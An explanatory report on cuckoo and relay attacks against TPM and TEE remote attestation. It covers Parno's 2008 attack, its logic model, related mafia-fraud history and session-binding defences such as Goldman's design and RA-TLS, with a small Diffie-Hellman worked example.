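# Cuckoo and relay attacks on remote attestation

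## What does remote attestation prove?

A relay attack on remote attestation, such as a cuckoo attack, lets a compromised machine pass for a trustworthy one. The compromised machine forwards the challenge to a genuine machine and returns that machine's valid answer as its own.

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a device proves to a distant party what hardware and software it runs. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the most common type of security chip, publishes a specification called *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025), which describes attestation as establishing that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software that nobody has modified without permission. People want this before they entrust something valuable to a computer they do not control. For example, a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to a machine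 unless it knows that the machine is in a good state, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on the subject.

Suppose a hospital wants to send records to a rented server. The hospital is the verifier, which sends the challenge and checks the answer. The server is the target machine, which the verifier wants to know about. The signed statement that comes back is the evidence.

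### One honest attestation

The process begins when the server powers on, long before the hospital asks anything. The processor first runs a small piece of firmware that is hard to alter. Before this firmware starts the next program, it computes a cryptographic hash of that program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes. This hash is called a measurement. The next program, usually a bootloader, measures the operating system kernel before starting it, and the kernel can then measure applications. Because each program's measurement is recorded before the program runs, a malicious program cannot prevent its own measurement.

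It could still try to erase the record afterwards, so the record sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. The chip keeps them in platform configuration registers (PCRs), and software has no command for writing a chosen value into one. The only way to change a register is to "extend" it, as the project documentation from tpm2-software (2020) explains. The chip joins the new measurement to the register's current value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

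new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". If the firmware records the bootloader's measurement m1 and the bootloader records the kernel's measurement m2, the register then holds H(H(0 ‖ m1) ‖ m2). Changing the kernel or the order of the two programs changes the final value. Malware that loads third can add a measurement m3, but it cannot find an input that restores the register's earlier value. The ordinary registers return to their starting values only when the TPM resets.

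The hospital sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number used once. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values, and the server returns this signed statement, called a "quote", to the hospital. The server usually also sends a log of the individual measurements, because the hospital can learn very little from the final hash alone. The hospital can replay the log through the extend formula and check whether the result matches the signed value.

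The hospital then makes four checks:

- The signature is valid under the public half of the chip's attestation key, the key that signs evidence.
- A chain of certificates leads from that key to a hardware maker the hospital trusts.
- The nonce in the evidence is the one the hospital just sent.
- The measurements match the expected values for software that the hospital has decided to accept.

If all four checks pass, it sends the records. The procedure is meant to make the machine report accurately on whatever software ran, but it does not prevent bad software from running. The verifier decides what to do with the report.

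Even in a genuine attestation, a measurement describes a program at the moment it was loaded, so the measurement stays the same if an attacker later takes over the running program through a bug. Sending a new nonce does not refresh the measurement either. *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation* (Tschofenig, 2026) gives the example of a bootloader, whose measurement normally changes when somebody updates the bootloader.

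### The TPM and its keys

Every TPM has a built-in key pair, the endorsement key, and normally a manufacturer's certificate showing that the key belongs to an authentic TPM. Because an endorsement key is unique to one chip, using it everywhere would let different services link a user's activity. TPMs therefore sign evidence with separate attestation keys, and a certificate authority has to confirm that each one is held in a TPM.

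The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) sets out the usual exchange:

1. The machine sends the authority the public half of its new attestation key, along with the certificate of its endorsement key.
2. The authority encrypts a challenge so that only the holder of that endorsement key can read it.
3. The TPM decrypts the challenge, which it will do only if the attestation key in question is loaded in the same chip, and the machine returns the result.
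4. The authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

A further rule stops software on the machine from getting the chip to sign a fake quote. Under the Trusted Computing Group's chip specification, *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), every statement a TPM generates about its own state begins with a fixed tag. The TPM will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that begins with that tag.

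All this makes a quote very hard to forge, but it does not tell the verifier which TPM signed it. In the specification's wording, the authority vouches that the key sits in an "unidentified but genuine TPM". Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, the 2008 paper that named the cuckoo attack, describes this as a weakness, since the certificate guarantees that a key belongs to some TPM, not to a specific one. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that an attestation key is of little value to a remote challenger who cannot associate it with the platform it represents. Its remedy is the platform certificate, in which a certifier (typically the computer's manufacturer) vouches that a particular TPM is physically bound to a particular machine. The group's 2025 guidance on certifying attestation keys treats recognising the expected TPM in the expected device as out of scope and refers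 readers to that certificate.

### The TEE and its report data

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area for code and data that the hardware isolates, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it with software. Cloud companies mostly offer it as a confidential VM, a virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The hospital's rented server would probably be a confidential VM today, because the hospital wants protection from the cloud company's administrators as well as from outside hackers.

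Attestation of a TEE follows the same four checks but uses different components. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) describes the Intel case. A small protected program from Intel runs on the same processor and generates the attestation key. Another Intel program certifies that key with a second key, derived from secrets in the processor, and Intel's certificate for the second key completes the chain. The evidence contains measurements of the confidential VM's initial state and of components it loaded later. It also contains an identifier unique to the processor, which Intel calls the PPID and this report calls by the general term chip ID. On its own, a chip ID doesn't show where the processor is or who owns it.

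This evidence includes report data, a signed 64-byte field that the protected software fills with a value of its choice. The software can put the verifier's nonce there. It can also put in the hash of a public key it has just generated, which links that key to the measured code. To rely on this link, the verifier must trust the measured program to put a correct value in the field and keep the matching private key secret.

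A TPM's quote describes a whole computer, using measurements that some other component has to send to the TPM, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. That component is the machine the TPM is attached to, so the quote is accurate only if the measurements came from the computer the verifier has in mind. A TEE's evidence describes code inside the processor whose keys sign the evidence, so measurement, execution and signing all happen in one package. This evidence is much harder to separate from the code it describes than a TPM's quote is to separate from a machine. But it covers only the protected code, and doesn't prove anything about the rest of the computer or about the machine at the other end of the verifier's network cable.

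### Which attacks the makers promise to resist

In 2008, Parno wrote that the TPM specification protected the private key and the registers against software attacks but gave no guarantees against determined hardware attacks. The Trusted Computing Group now requires the TPM to resist all software attacks and also the physical attacks implied by the chip's Protection Profile, the document that defines what evaluators test. The requirement does not cover physical attacks outside that profile.

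TEE makers design for a host that may be hostile. Google's review of Intel TDX 1.5 says the design is meant to withstand attackers including the operating system, the BIOS, the software that manages the virtual machines, and other virtual machines on the same computer. Intel does not promise availability, since whoever runs the host can refuse to run the protected virtual machine. Memory encryption also protects against some physical attacks, such as removing memory chips and reading their contents.

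The guarantee of remote attestation does not cover active hardware tampering. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed on the memory bus of recent server processors. Intel said in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that the work did not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, and SecurityWeek reported that AMD took the same position. Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of attacks of this type at under $1,000. They classify them as active tampering, whereas Intel calls the device a "passive interposer" because it only reads encrypted data. Under either label, neither company promises to protect a processor from an owner who attaches equipment to its memory bus.

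Some attacks can extract attestation keys, which let the attacker forge evidence. A relay attack doesn't require a stolen key or forged evidence, because a genuine platform can work exactly as its manufacturer promised and still produce the answer that deceives the verifier.

### Secure channels: Diffie-Hellman and TLS

The hospital wants to know that good software is running somewhere, and it also wants to send records to that software over a network that other people can read and alter. The usual tool for this is TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Its current version, TLS 1.3, normally begins with Diffie-Hellman key agreement.

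Diffie-Hellman lets two parties create a shared secret by exchanging only public messages. In its simplest form both sides know a large prime number p and a base g, neither of which is secret. "Mod p" means the remainder after division by p, so 12 mod 5 is 2.

1. The client picks a secret number a and sends A = g^a mod p.
2. The server picks a secret number b and sends B = g^b mod p.
3. The client computes B^a mod p, and the server computes A^b mod p.

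Both sides compute the same number, g^(ab) mod p, because raising g to the power b and then a gives the same result as a and then b. They derive the keys that encrypt the connection from this number. An eavesdropper sees p, g, A and B, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out a from A when the numbers are as large as those in real use. Most TLS connections today use elliptic curves instead of remainders, but the pattern of messages is the same. In TLS 1.3 the two sides normally choose a new a and b for every connection, so these values are called ephemeral.

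A and B don't identify who sent them, so someone who controls the network can intercept A, reply with a public value of their own, and run a separate exchange with the real server. The client and server then each share a different secret with the interceptor, and neither can detect this from its own calculations. The interceptor decrypts each message, reads it, and encrypts it again for the other side.

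TLS uses the server's certificate to prevent this attack. After an applicant shows control of a domain name, a certificate authority signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to that name. During the handshake, the server hashes the messages exchanged so far, including A and B, and signs this transcript hash with the private key that belongs to its certificate. If an interceptor swaps in another public value, the client and server have different transcripts, so the client's check of the signature fails. The interceptor cannot make a valid replacement without the server's private key.

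A TLS certificate shows who controls the name at the other end of a connection, but not what software runs there. *Separate but Together*, by Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, distinguishes this assurance of the endpoint's identity and administrative control from attestation, which concerns the internal state of the protected environment. A client may receive a valid certificate and valid attestation evidence during one connection and still have no proof that both came from the same machine, unless the protocol ties them together cryptographically.

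### Replay and relay

The two words look alike and people mix them up. Even Parno's paper calls the cuckoo attack a "replay attack" in one place.

In a replay, the attacker records an answer and presents it again later. A server could save a quote from last month, when it still ran clean software, and send it after installing malware. The nonce prevents this because the old quote contains last month's number and the hospital has just chosen a new one. Nobody can put the new number into the old quote without invalidating the signature.

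In a relay attack, the compromised server forwards the hospital's nonce to a genuine platform, which signs it a moment later. The evidence is therefore new and contains the correct nonce, so it passes the hospital's nonce check. Using a longer or more random nonce does not prevent this.

Besides freshness, Birkholz and colleagues require evidence to be securely associated with the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick the verifier into accepting claims from a different and perhaps more trustworthy one. Their architecture does not specify a protocol for this, so designers must provide one. The four checks do not meet the requirement either, because a maker's certificate normally covers a whole class of devices and the expected measurements are the same for every machine with the same software. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops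 on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. To tell them apart, the company needs information about individual devices, such as their public keys, in addition to the maker's endorsement.

Without such information or a link between the evidence and the connection that delivered it, the hospital cannot conclude that the evidence came from its rented server. It can conclude from valid evidence only that some authentic platform running this software answered this challenge.

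## How does the cuckoo attack work, and why do signed measurements not stop it?

Parno presented the cuckoo attack at a USENIX workshop in July 2008. In his example, the victim, Alice, wants to check whether a PC, perhaps a friend's, runs software she can trust before she reads confidential documents on it.

Parno's scenario is fairly favorable to Alice. She carries a checking device, such as a phone or a special-purpose USB fob, which talks to the PC for her and does so little else that she can reasonably trust it. Someone she trusts, possibly Alice herself, vouches that nobody has tampered with the PC's hardware. The PC also contains a genuine, working TPM, but Alice doesn't know the TPM's public key. Parno complains that the TPM specifications and the research literature had skipped this problem by assuming that users somehow already had the key.

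The attacker has put malware on the PC and owns a second computer elsewhere, which has an authentic TPM of its own. The attack then goes like this:

1. Alice connects her checking device to the PC, and the device asks for the TPM's public key and certificate.
2. The malware keeps this request away from the PC's own TPM and sends it over the internet to the attacker's computer.
3. The attacker's computer sends back its own TPM's public key and endorsement certificate, and the malware passes them to the device. The certificate is valid because the remote TPM is authentic.
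4. The device chooses a nonce and asks for a quote. The malware forwards the nonce.
5. The attacker's computer has started exactly the software that Alice hopes to find on the PC. Its TPM signs the nonce and the register values.
6. The malware returns this quote. The device finds nothing wrong with the signature, the certificate, the nonce or the measurements, and tells Alice that the PC is safe.

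Alice types in her password and the malware reads it. Her device could instead encrypt a secret so that only the TPM that answered can decrypt it, but the attacker has that TPM. The specification of the time did not guarantee that a TPM would resist an attacker with physical access, so Parno counts those secrets as lost too. The PC's own TPM may hold an accurate record of the malware, but no one has requested a quote from it.

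The attack is named after the cuckoo, which replaces another bird's egg with its own, so the victim feeds the chick as if it were hers. Similarly, the attacker substitutes a TPM for Alice's, and she treats it as the one in her PC.

### The grandmasters and the jeweller

The trick is older than the TPM. *Complexity of distance fraud attacks in graph-based distance bounding* (2014) credits Conway with a 1976 puzzle in which a girl who barely knows chess plays two grandmasters by post, taking white against Fischer and black against Spassky. When Spassky's first move arrives, she sends it to Fischer as her own, then returns Fischer's reply to Spassky. The grandmasters are playing each other, so she wins one game or draws both.

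Cryptographers began studying relay attacks in the 1980s, after Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir designed a way for a card to prove that it holds a secret without revealing anything about it. The New York Times quoted Shamir as saying that he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times and the owners still could not impersonate him. At the Crypto conference in 1987, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio showed in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* how the owners could impersonate him on his first visit.

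In their example, a customer pays by card at a Mafia-owned restaurant while a member of the same gang presents a fake card to buy a diamond at a jeweller's shop. A secret radio link joins the fake card to the restaurant's equipment. The link carries each of the jeweller's questions to the customer's real card and carries the card's answer back, so the jeweller concludes that the customer is standing in the shop. The attack works without the gang ever learning the card's secret. Desmedt and his colleagues named this "mafia fraud" after Shamir's remark.

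In the cuckoo attack, Alice's checking device corresponds to the jeweller, her PC to the fake card, and the remote TPM to the customer's real card. Parno cites mafia fraud as a related problem from research on access control. He also notes that an earlier paper on public kiosks recognised the danger of such an attack on a TPM, though without his name for it, and Goldman and colleagues had dealt with relayed attestation in 2006.

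Intercepting a Diffie-Hellman exchange is different from a relay attack, and TLS prevents it with a signature. *Secure Object Identification*, by Alkassar, Stüble and Sadeghi, distinguishes the two by the attacker's aim. An interceptor wants the contents of a conversation, while mafia fraud, a relay attack, targets the identification of a physical object, and authentication built into the protocol doesn't stop it. The relay can forward every message unchanged, so the signatures still verify.

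According to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), most authors use "relay attack" and "mafia fraud" interchangeably, but some reserve "relay attack" for an attacker who cannot modify the messages. The distinction matters little for attestation, because changing a signed quote would only invalidate it.

### What the evidence still proves

None of the four checks on Alice's device malfunctions. Each one establishes something true about the remote TPM.

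The signature proves that whoever holds a particular private key signed this nonce together with these register values. The malware cannot alter the quote, but the attack does not require altering it.

The certificate proves that the private key belongs to an authentic TPM. A TPM is normally tied to one computer because it is soldered to the motherboard, but a signature contains no evidence of that physical connection. For example, Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel (2019), in *simTPM*, built a TPM on a phone's SIM card and had to design a separate way to bind it to the phone, since anyone can move a SIM card to another handset.

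The nonce still proves that the quote is fresh, so the attacker has to relay messages in real time. *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) makes the same point about the card fraud, where the answers from the customer's card are useless once the card has finished. The only limit on how far the quote has travelled is how long the device waits for it.

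The measurements are the weakest of the four when the attacker owns the machine that answers. An owner who replaces the firmware that takes the first measurement can have it send the TPM the hashes of good software while the machine runs something else. *SGXIO* (2017) assumes such an attacker, who can feed a remote TPM at will until it produces a valid quote. The attacker doesn't need to run the software that Alice wants to see. A TEE's measurements are harder to fake in this way. If the processor's hardware is intact, they prove that a genuine processor loaded that code, though that processor may be in another building.

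Privacy features help the attacker. Version 1.2 of the TPM specification added Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a chip prove that an authentic TPM signed a quote without revealing to the verifier which one. Parno notes in a footnote that this property allows the cuckoo attack.

De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, describe the same difficulty with Intel SGX, an earlier Intel TEE that protects single programs. SGX used short-lived keys certified with a group signature, which shows only that some member of a group signed. Even if a user establishes that the current key belongs to the laptop in front of them, they must do so again when the key changes. With a permanent public key, a verifier could at least remember the key, or notice that one chip was attesting for two machines.

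### Parno's logic model

Parno also wrote the situation out in predicate logic to find which of Alice's beliefs lets the attacker in. The model uses seven predicates, which are statements that may hold for a person p, a computer c or a TPM t:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TrustedPerson(p) | The user trusts p |
| SaysSecure(p, c) | p says that c is physically secure |
| PhysSecure(c) | c is physically secure |
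| On(t, c) | t is inside c |
| CompSaysOn(c, t) | c says that t is inside it |
| TrustedT(t) | The user can trust t |
| TrustedC(c) | The user can trust c |

Six axioms connect them. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "implies".

1. A trusted person's word settles whether a computer is physically secure: TrustedPerson(p) ∧ SaysSecure(p, c) → PhysSecure(c).
2. Nobody can trust a TPM inside a physically insecure computer: On(t, c) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(c) → ¬TrustedT(t).
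3. A TPM inside a physically secure computer deserves trust: On(t, c) ∧ PhysSecure(c) → TrustedT(t).
4. A computer with a trusted TPM inside deserves trust: On(t, c) ∧ TrustedT(t) → TrustedC(c).
5. A computer with an untrusted TPM inside does not: On(t, c) ∧ ¬TrustedT(t) → ¬TrustedC(c).
6. If a computer says that a TPM is inside it, the TPM is inside it: CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c).

Axiom 4 stands for the whole process of checking the quote and the measurements, on the assumption that both pass.

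Five assumptions describe the attack. Call Alice's PC C, the attacker's computer M and the attacker's TPM T.

1. Alice trusts herself.
2. Alice says that C is physically secure.
3. T is inside M.
4. M is not physically secure.
5. Malware makes C say that T is inside C.

The derivation follows mechanically:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(Alice) | Given by assumption 1 |
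| 2 | SaysSecure(Alice, C) | Given by assumption 2 |
| 3 | PhysSecure(C) | Follows from lines 1 and 2 by axiom 1 |
| 4 | CompSaysOn(C, T) | Given by assumption 5 |
| 5 | On(T, C) | Follows from line 4 by axiom 6 |
| 6 | TrustedT(T) | Follows from lines 3 and 5 by axiom 3 |
| 7 | TrustedC(C) | Follows from lines 5 and 6 by axiom 4 |
| 8 | On(T, M) | Given by assumption 3 |
| 9 | ¬PhysSecure(M) | Given by assumption 4 |
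| 10 | ¬TrustedT(T) | Follows from lines 8 and 9 by axiom 2 |
| 11 | ¬TrustedC(C) | Follows from lines 5 and 10 by axiom 5 |

Lines 7 and 11 contradict each other because together they imply that Alice's PC is both trusted and untrusted. In a real attack, Alice does not know about M, so her reasoning stops at line 7 and she starts typing.

Parno blames axiom 6 because the other five are part of the problem he set out to solve. Axiom 1 lets people vouch for hardware they can see. Axioms 2 and 3 describe a chip that resists software attacks but not physical ones, and without axioms 4 and 5 a TPM would be pointless. Only axiom 6 has Alice take the word of the machine she suspects. It must be replaced with something better, not just removed, because without it she could not conclude that any TPM is inside any computer.

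The contradiction depends on assumption 4. If M belongs to an honest stranger who keeps it physically secure, line 9 fails, and lines 10 and 11 fail with it. Line 7 still holds, so the model implies, without contradiction, that a PC full of malware can be trusted. An extra axiom that a TPM can be inside only one computer would restore the contradiction, this time between lines 5 and 8. Alice makes the same mistake whether or not M is physically secure, so an attacker can deceive her without tampering with a chip.

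### Two repairs that fail

If the malware needs a remote TPM, it seems that Alice could just cut the connection. Parno considers several ways to do it. She could unplug the PC herself, though it is hard to tell whether an infected laptop has really switched off its wireless card. The checking device could plug into the Ethernet socket and jam the wireless network. Bengio and colleagues had proposed something similar for identity cards in 1991, namely a reader that closes into a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, while it questions the card. This is reasonable for the jeweller, because the gang's fake card doesn't contain the customer's secret and cannot answer alone. (Alkassar and colleagues point out that it is less practical for aircraft, which also need to identify themselves.)

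Disconnecting the network does not protect Alice, because the attacker has physical possession of the remote TPM and can extract its private key. To imitate the TPM perfectly in software, without a network connection, the malware then needs only that key, the TPM's endorsement certificate and a list of register values that Alice would accept. This result follows from the logic model, in which no axiom or assumption involves a network, so removing the network does not resolve the contradiction.

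The second idea is to remove the malware first, which would eliminate assumption 5 and, with it, the contradiction. But this is circular, because Alice wanted to talk to the TPM to find out whether the PC has malware.

Parno considers two ways to break the circle. The first is to ask the PC for its TPM's key and hope that the PC is clean, perhaps because it is new. But he cites reports of iPods and digital photo frames that were sold with viruses already on them. The second is a system called Pioneer, which makes the PC perform a calculation that takes longer if malware is hiding itself. To use Pioneer, Alice must still disconnect the PC from the network, and she must know details of its hardware that few users know.

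The same attack can defeat attempts to clean an infected device. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues consider a user who has found malware on a device and orders it to reset, update or erase itself. The malware can forward the order to a different device, which obeys and returns valid proof that it did. The user then believes that the infected device is clean.

### Whose platform answers?

Parno's attacker owns the remote TPM and can take it apart. Other versions of the attack need less, and one needs no chip at all. A defence that works against one version can fail against another.

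The answering machine may belong to an honest third party who doesn't know it is helping an attacker. It only has to accept challenges from strangers, like a server that offers attestation to every client. Rezabek and colleagues treat relaying to a separate, honest machine as the primary threat in their setting, where the attacker controls the host's software but cannot touch the hardware.

*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019) demonstrates a closely related attack on Bluetooth pairing. A user wants to pair a phone with a second device and compares the six-digit codes on both screens. The second device is compromised and shows the code from a third device that the attacker has hidden in the next room. The codes match, the user confirms, and the phone pairs with the hidden device. The compromised device needed only a full-screen app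 that received the code over mobile data. The third device ran its normal software, although the attacker had to switch it into pairing mode.

In this first case the attacker cannot look inside the platform that answers, so they cannot read a secret that the verifier encrypts to a key that exists only on that platform. But the attacker does get whatever the verifier gives to the target machine itself, which for Alice means everything she types.

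In Parno's original version, the attacker owns a genuine platform, chooses the software and timing, and can attach equipment to the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) gives a current example in which an organisation publishes certificates to vouch for its own machines. The attacker starts a TEE on a machine within physical reach, obtains genuine evidence from it, then downloads the organisation's certificate chain and presents the two together. Both are authentic, and verification passes because the verifier doesn't detect that they come from different machines. A secret encrypted to the answering platform is no longer safe, since the attacker may be able to break open the hardware.

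An attacker who extracts a certified attestation key can use it on any computer to sign any nonce and any measurements, offline and as often as needed. This isn't strictly a relay, because no second machine takes part. *ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018), which studies SGX, distinguishes the two attacks. In a relay attack, the attacker redirects the attestation, and then the secrets that follow it, to a platform the verifier didn't intend. With a leaked key, the attacker emulates a protected environment that doesn't exist. The paper proposes a separate defence for each attack, and the one against emulation starts the target machine from an attached device. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave hardware attacks out of their model, so their analysis covers only uncompromised chips.

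### Why no check of the answers can help

Parno's model concerns TPMs and one kind of user. The same reasoning applies to any attestation protocol in which:

- a genuine platform gives the same kind of answer to anyone who asks;
- the verifier judges only the content of the answers; and
- the verifier knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the right platform from others of its type.

Compare an honest run, in which the target machine's own chip answers, with a relay in which a different genuine chip answers. The verifier sends random challenges in both. It receives a valid certificate, a correct nonce and acceptable measurements in both. The two chips have different keys, but the verifier has no reason to prefer one key to the other. Whatever rule it applies to this material, the result is

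Pr[accept | relay] = Pr[accept | honest run]

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define two conditions for a successful protocol. It is complete if the verifier accepts the right chip with probability 1 − negl(l), and secure if the verifier accepts a wrong chip with probability at most negl(l). Here l is the security parameter, roughly the strength of the cryptography in bits, and negl(l) is at most 1/2^l. With l = 128, the verifier would have to accept nearly every honest run and almost no relays, which is impossible if it is equally likely to accept either. Longer keys don't help, because they make both conditions stricter but leave the two probabilities equal.

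The genuine chip cannot prevent the attack either, because it receives a properly formed challenge and answers it exactly as it would for a verifier next to it. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues note that the chip doesn't even have information about which device it is in. The attack therefore works even when the verifier and the chip both follow the protocol correctly.

Some people had suggested mutual identification, in which the card also learns who is questioning it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the attackers can forward those messages too. In the restaurant, the customer's card would receive the jeweller's proof of identity along with the jeweller's questions. Mutual identification could still help if the card's owner could see the name and object to it, but a TPM in a distant computer has no expected name to check it against.

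Many identification protocols have proofs of security, but Alkassar and colleagues explain that these proofs often exclude relays by definition. A protocol can satisfy such a definition and still give Alice no protection against a relay. Some definitions let the attacker question the genuine party only before the attack begins. Others allow questions during the attack, but count a protocol as secure if relaying every message is the only way to cheat.

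Cryptographers repaired many early protocols by adding a missing name to a signed message. Sethi and colleagues explain that this repair isn't available when the user identifies a device by looking at it or touching it, because "the machine in front of me" is not a string of bits that can go into a hash or a signature. When they modelled pairing protocols with the checking tool ProVerif, they gave each device an identity that the model could use to compare events but could never send in a message. ProVerif then found the attack, which had not shown up in earlier models.

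### What a defence has to change

The argument needs all three of its conditions, so a defence against the relay has to make at least one of them false.

A platform could include in its evidence a value tied to the keys of one connection, so that evidence made for the attacker's connection would not fit the verifier's. How much this helps depends on the verifier's goal. Alkassar and colleagues say that not knowing where the other party is does no harm when the aim is only to set up keys with a logical entity, such as a service. A hospital that wants good software to process its records may not mind which machine does the work, but Alice needs to verify the particular PC her keyboard is attached to. *PRA-TLS* (2026) also ties the evidence to the machine. One component encrypts the nonce with a key that only TEEs on the same machine can derive, and another tries to decrypt it. If the evidence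 came from another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

The verifier could also judge an answer by something other than its content, such as its path or how long it took. Parno models a direct wire by replacing axiom 6 with HwSaysOn(t, c) → On(t, c), where HwSaysOn means that a hardwired channel connects the user to the TPM in the machine. He prefers a special port because an ordinary cable isn't enough.

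De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a confidential meeting whose host wants proof that the guests' phones have their microphones off. Even when a cable connects a guest's phone to the host's device, the phone can forward the request by radio to an accomplice's phone elsewhere, whose microphone really is off. This is possible because the operating system sits between the phone's socket and the chip. Having the chip accept only challenges that arrive by cable is not enough either, because the accomplice can plug a second device into the distant phone and repeat the challenge there. A verifier could instead time the response, because a relay over a distance takes longer, but Parno found the TPMs of 2008 too slow and irregular for this.

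Finally, the verifier could know beforehand which platform to expect. This replaces axiom 6 with TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c), which means that a person whom the user trusts says which TPM is inside the computer. *SGXIO* uses this approach within a single computer, where a protected program uses the TPM to check whether the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, is sound. Although the program and the TPM are in the same computer, a compromised hypervisor can relay the program's messages to a TPM somewhere else. The program therefore stores the right TPM's attestation key in advance, encrypted so that only the same processor can recover it.

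The first person to record that key still has to learn it from somewhere. Parno points out that whoever issues a certificate tying a TPM to a particular machine must first find out which TPM is inside, and so faces the same problem as Alice.

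## Does binding the evidence to a session key stop the relay?

Session binding, the defence mentioned above, includes in the evidence a value tied to one connection's keys. An attacker can still relay every message between the hospital and a genuine platform, but can no longer read them, because the hospital accepts only evidence that matches the keys it is using.

Sending the challenge through an encrypted tunnel does not by itself stop the relay. A compromised server at one end of the tunnel can decrypt the challenge, pass it to a trusted server, and send the answer back through the same tunnel. Goldman, Perez and Sailer pointed this out in *Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (2006), two years before Parno named the cuckoo attack.

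### A worked example

Take the Diffie-Hellman exchange described earlier, with the unrealistically small values p = 23 and g = 5.

| Party | Secret number | Public value |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 6 | 5^6 mod 23 = 8 |
| Genuine platform | 15 | 5^15 mod 23 = 19 |
| Attacker | 13 | 5^13 mod 23 = 21 |

The attacker controls the target machine and therefore has the private key of its TLS certificate. That lets the attacker sign the handshake correctly.

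Suppose first that the evidence contains only a nonce:

1. The client sends its public value, 8, and a nonce.
2. The attacker replies with 21. The client computes 21^6 mod 23 = 18, and the attacker computes 8^13 mod 23 = 18, so they share the key 18.
3. The attacker opens a second connection to the genuine platform, sends 21 there too, and receives 19. These two share the key 7.
4. The attacker forwards the nonce to the platform and passes the resulting evidence back to the client.

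The evidence is genuine and the nonce is correct, so the client sends its records, encrypted with key 18. The attacker decrypts and reads them. The attacker can then encrypt them again with key 7 and have the platform process them, so the client gets the results it expected.

Now suppose the platform's software puts 19 into the evidence, and the client checks that 19 is the public value it received. If the attacker sends 21, the check fails. The attacker cannot change the 19 in the evidence without invalidating the signature.

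If the attacker sends 19 instead, the check passes, but the client computes 19^6 mod 23 = 2 as the key. To compute this key, the attacker would need the client's secret 6 or the platform's secret 15, but it has only its own secret, 13. The attacker could pass the client's 8 on to the platform, which would compute 8^15 mod 23 = 2. But then the client has a private connection to the genuine platform, and the attacker is just carrying encrypted messages, which it can still delay or drop.

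Attested TLS combines TLS with remote attestation. Some designs put a key that the server keeps for months into the evidence, while others use a key that exists for a single connection, and this difference matters when a key leaks.

### Goldman's platform certificate

Goldman and his colleagues worked with TPMs and SSL, the predecessor of TLS. In their design, the server measures its public key by extending a hash of the key, or of its certificate, into the TPM's registers and adding an entry to the log. The client compares this entry with the key it saw in the handshake. If a compromised server relays the challenge to another machine, the log that comes back contains the other machine's key.

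This doesn't help if someone steals the server's private key. Revoking the certificate was not much of an answer in 2006, because web browsers did not check the lists of revoked certificates. Goldman and colleagues therefore add a "Platform Property" certificate, in which a certificate authority ties the server's domain name to the attestation key in its TPM. They conclude that a stolen SSL key is of no use to an attacker, who has two options:

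- The attacker can present the platform certificate of their own machine, but it has the wrong domain name.
- The attacker can present the victim's platform certificate, but it doesn't match the attestation key that signs the attacker's quote.

Weinhold and colleagues are right to disagree, because the attacker has a third option, which is to relay the challenge to the victim's own server. That server's TPM signs with the attestation key named in the platform certificate, and its log contains the same SSL key that the attacker has copied. Everything matches, even though the client's connection ends at the attacker's computer. Goldman and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot create a bogus quote without the victim's attestation key, but this doesn't rule out the relay, because the victim's server supplies a real quote.

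The design still stops relays to every machine except the one whose key leaked. In its version for virtual machines, a privileged part of the system can also log a certificate as invalid so that later quotes reveal the revocation, but this helps only after someone has noticed the theft.

### RA-TLS: a key hash in the report data

A similar idea works with TEEs. *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) describes Intel's RA-TLS design. The protected program generates a new TLS key pair whenever it starts. It puts a hash of the public key into the report data, obtains signed evidence, and includes the evidence in a self-signed certificate. The client verifies the evidence and checks that the hash matches the key in the certificate.

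A compromised server can copy the genuine platform's certificate, which is public, but it cannot sign a handshake with the matching private key, because that key stays inside the TEE. In the worked example, the attacker could send 21 but could not sign the messages containing 21.

RA-TLS requires no change to the TLS protocol. Its main software overhead is a larger certificate, which is at least 11,000 bytes with Intel's newer kind of evidence, compared with about 1,100 bytes for a typical website's certificate.

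Its weakness is that the program obtains the evidence when it creates the key, not when a client connects, so the evidence contains no nonce from the client. Knauth and colleagues rely on time stamps instead, so a client can reject evidence it considers too old. They also suggest short expiry times and replacing keys regularly. Until the evidence expires, anyone who steals the private key can use it with the old certificate on any computer.

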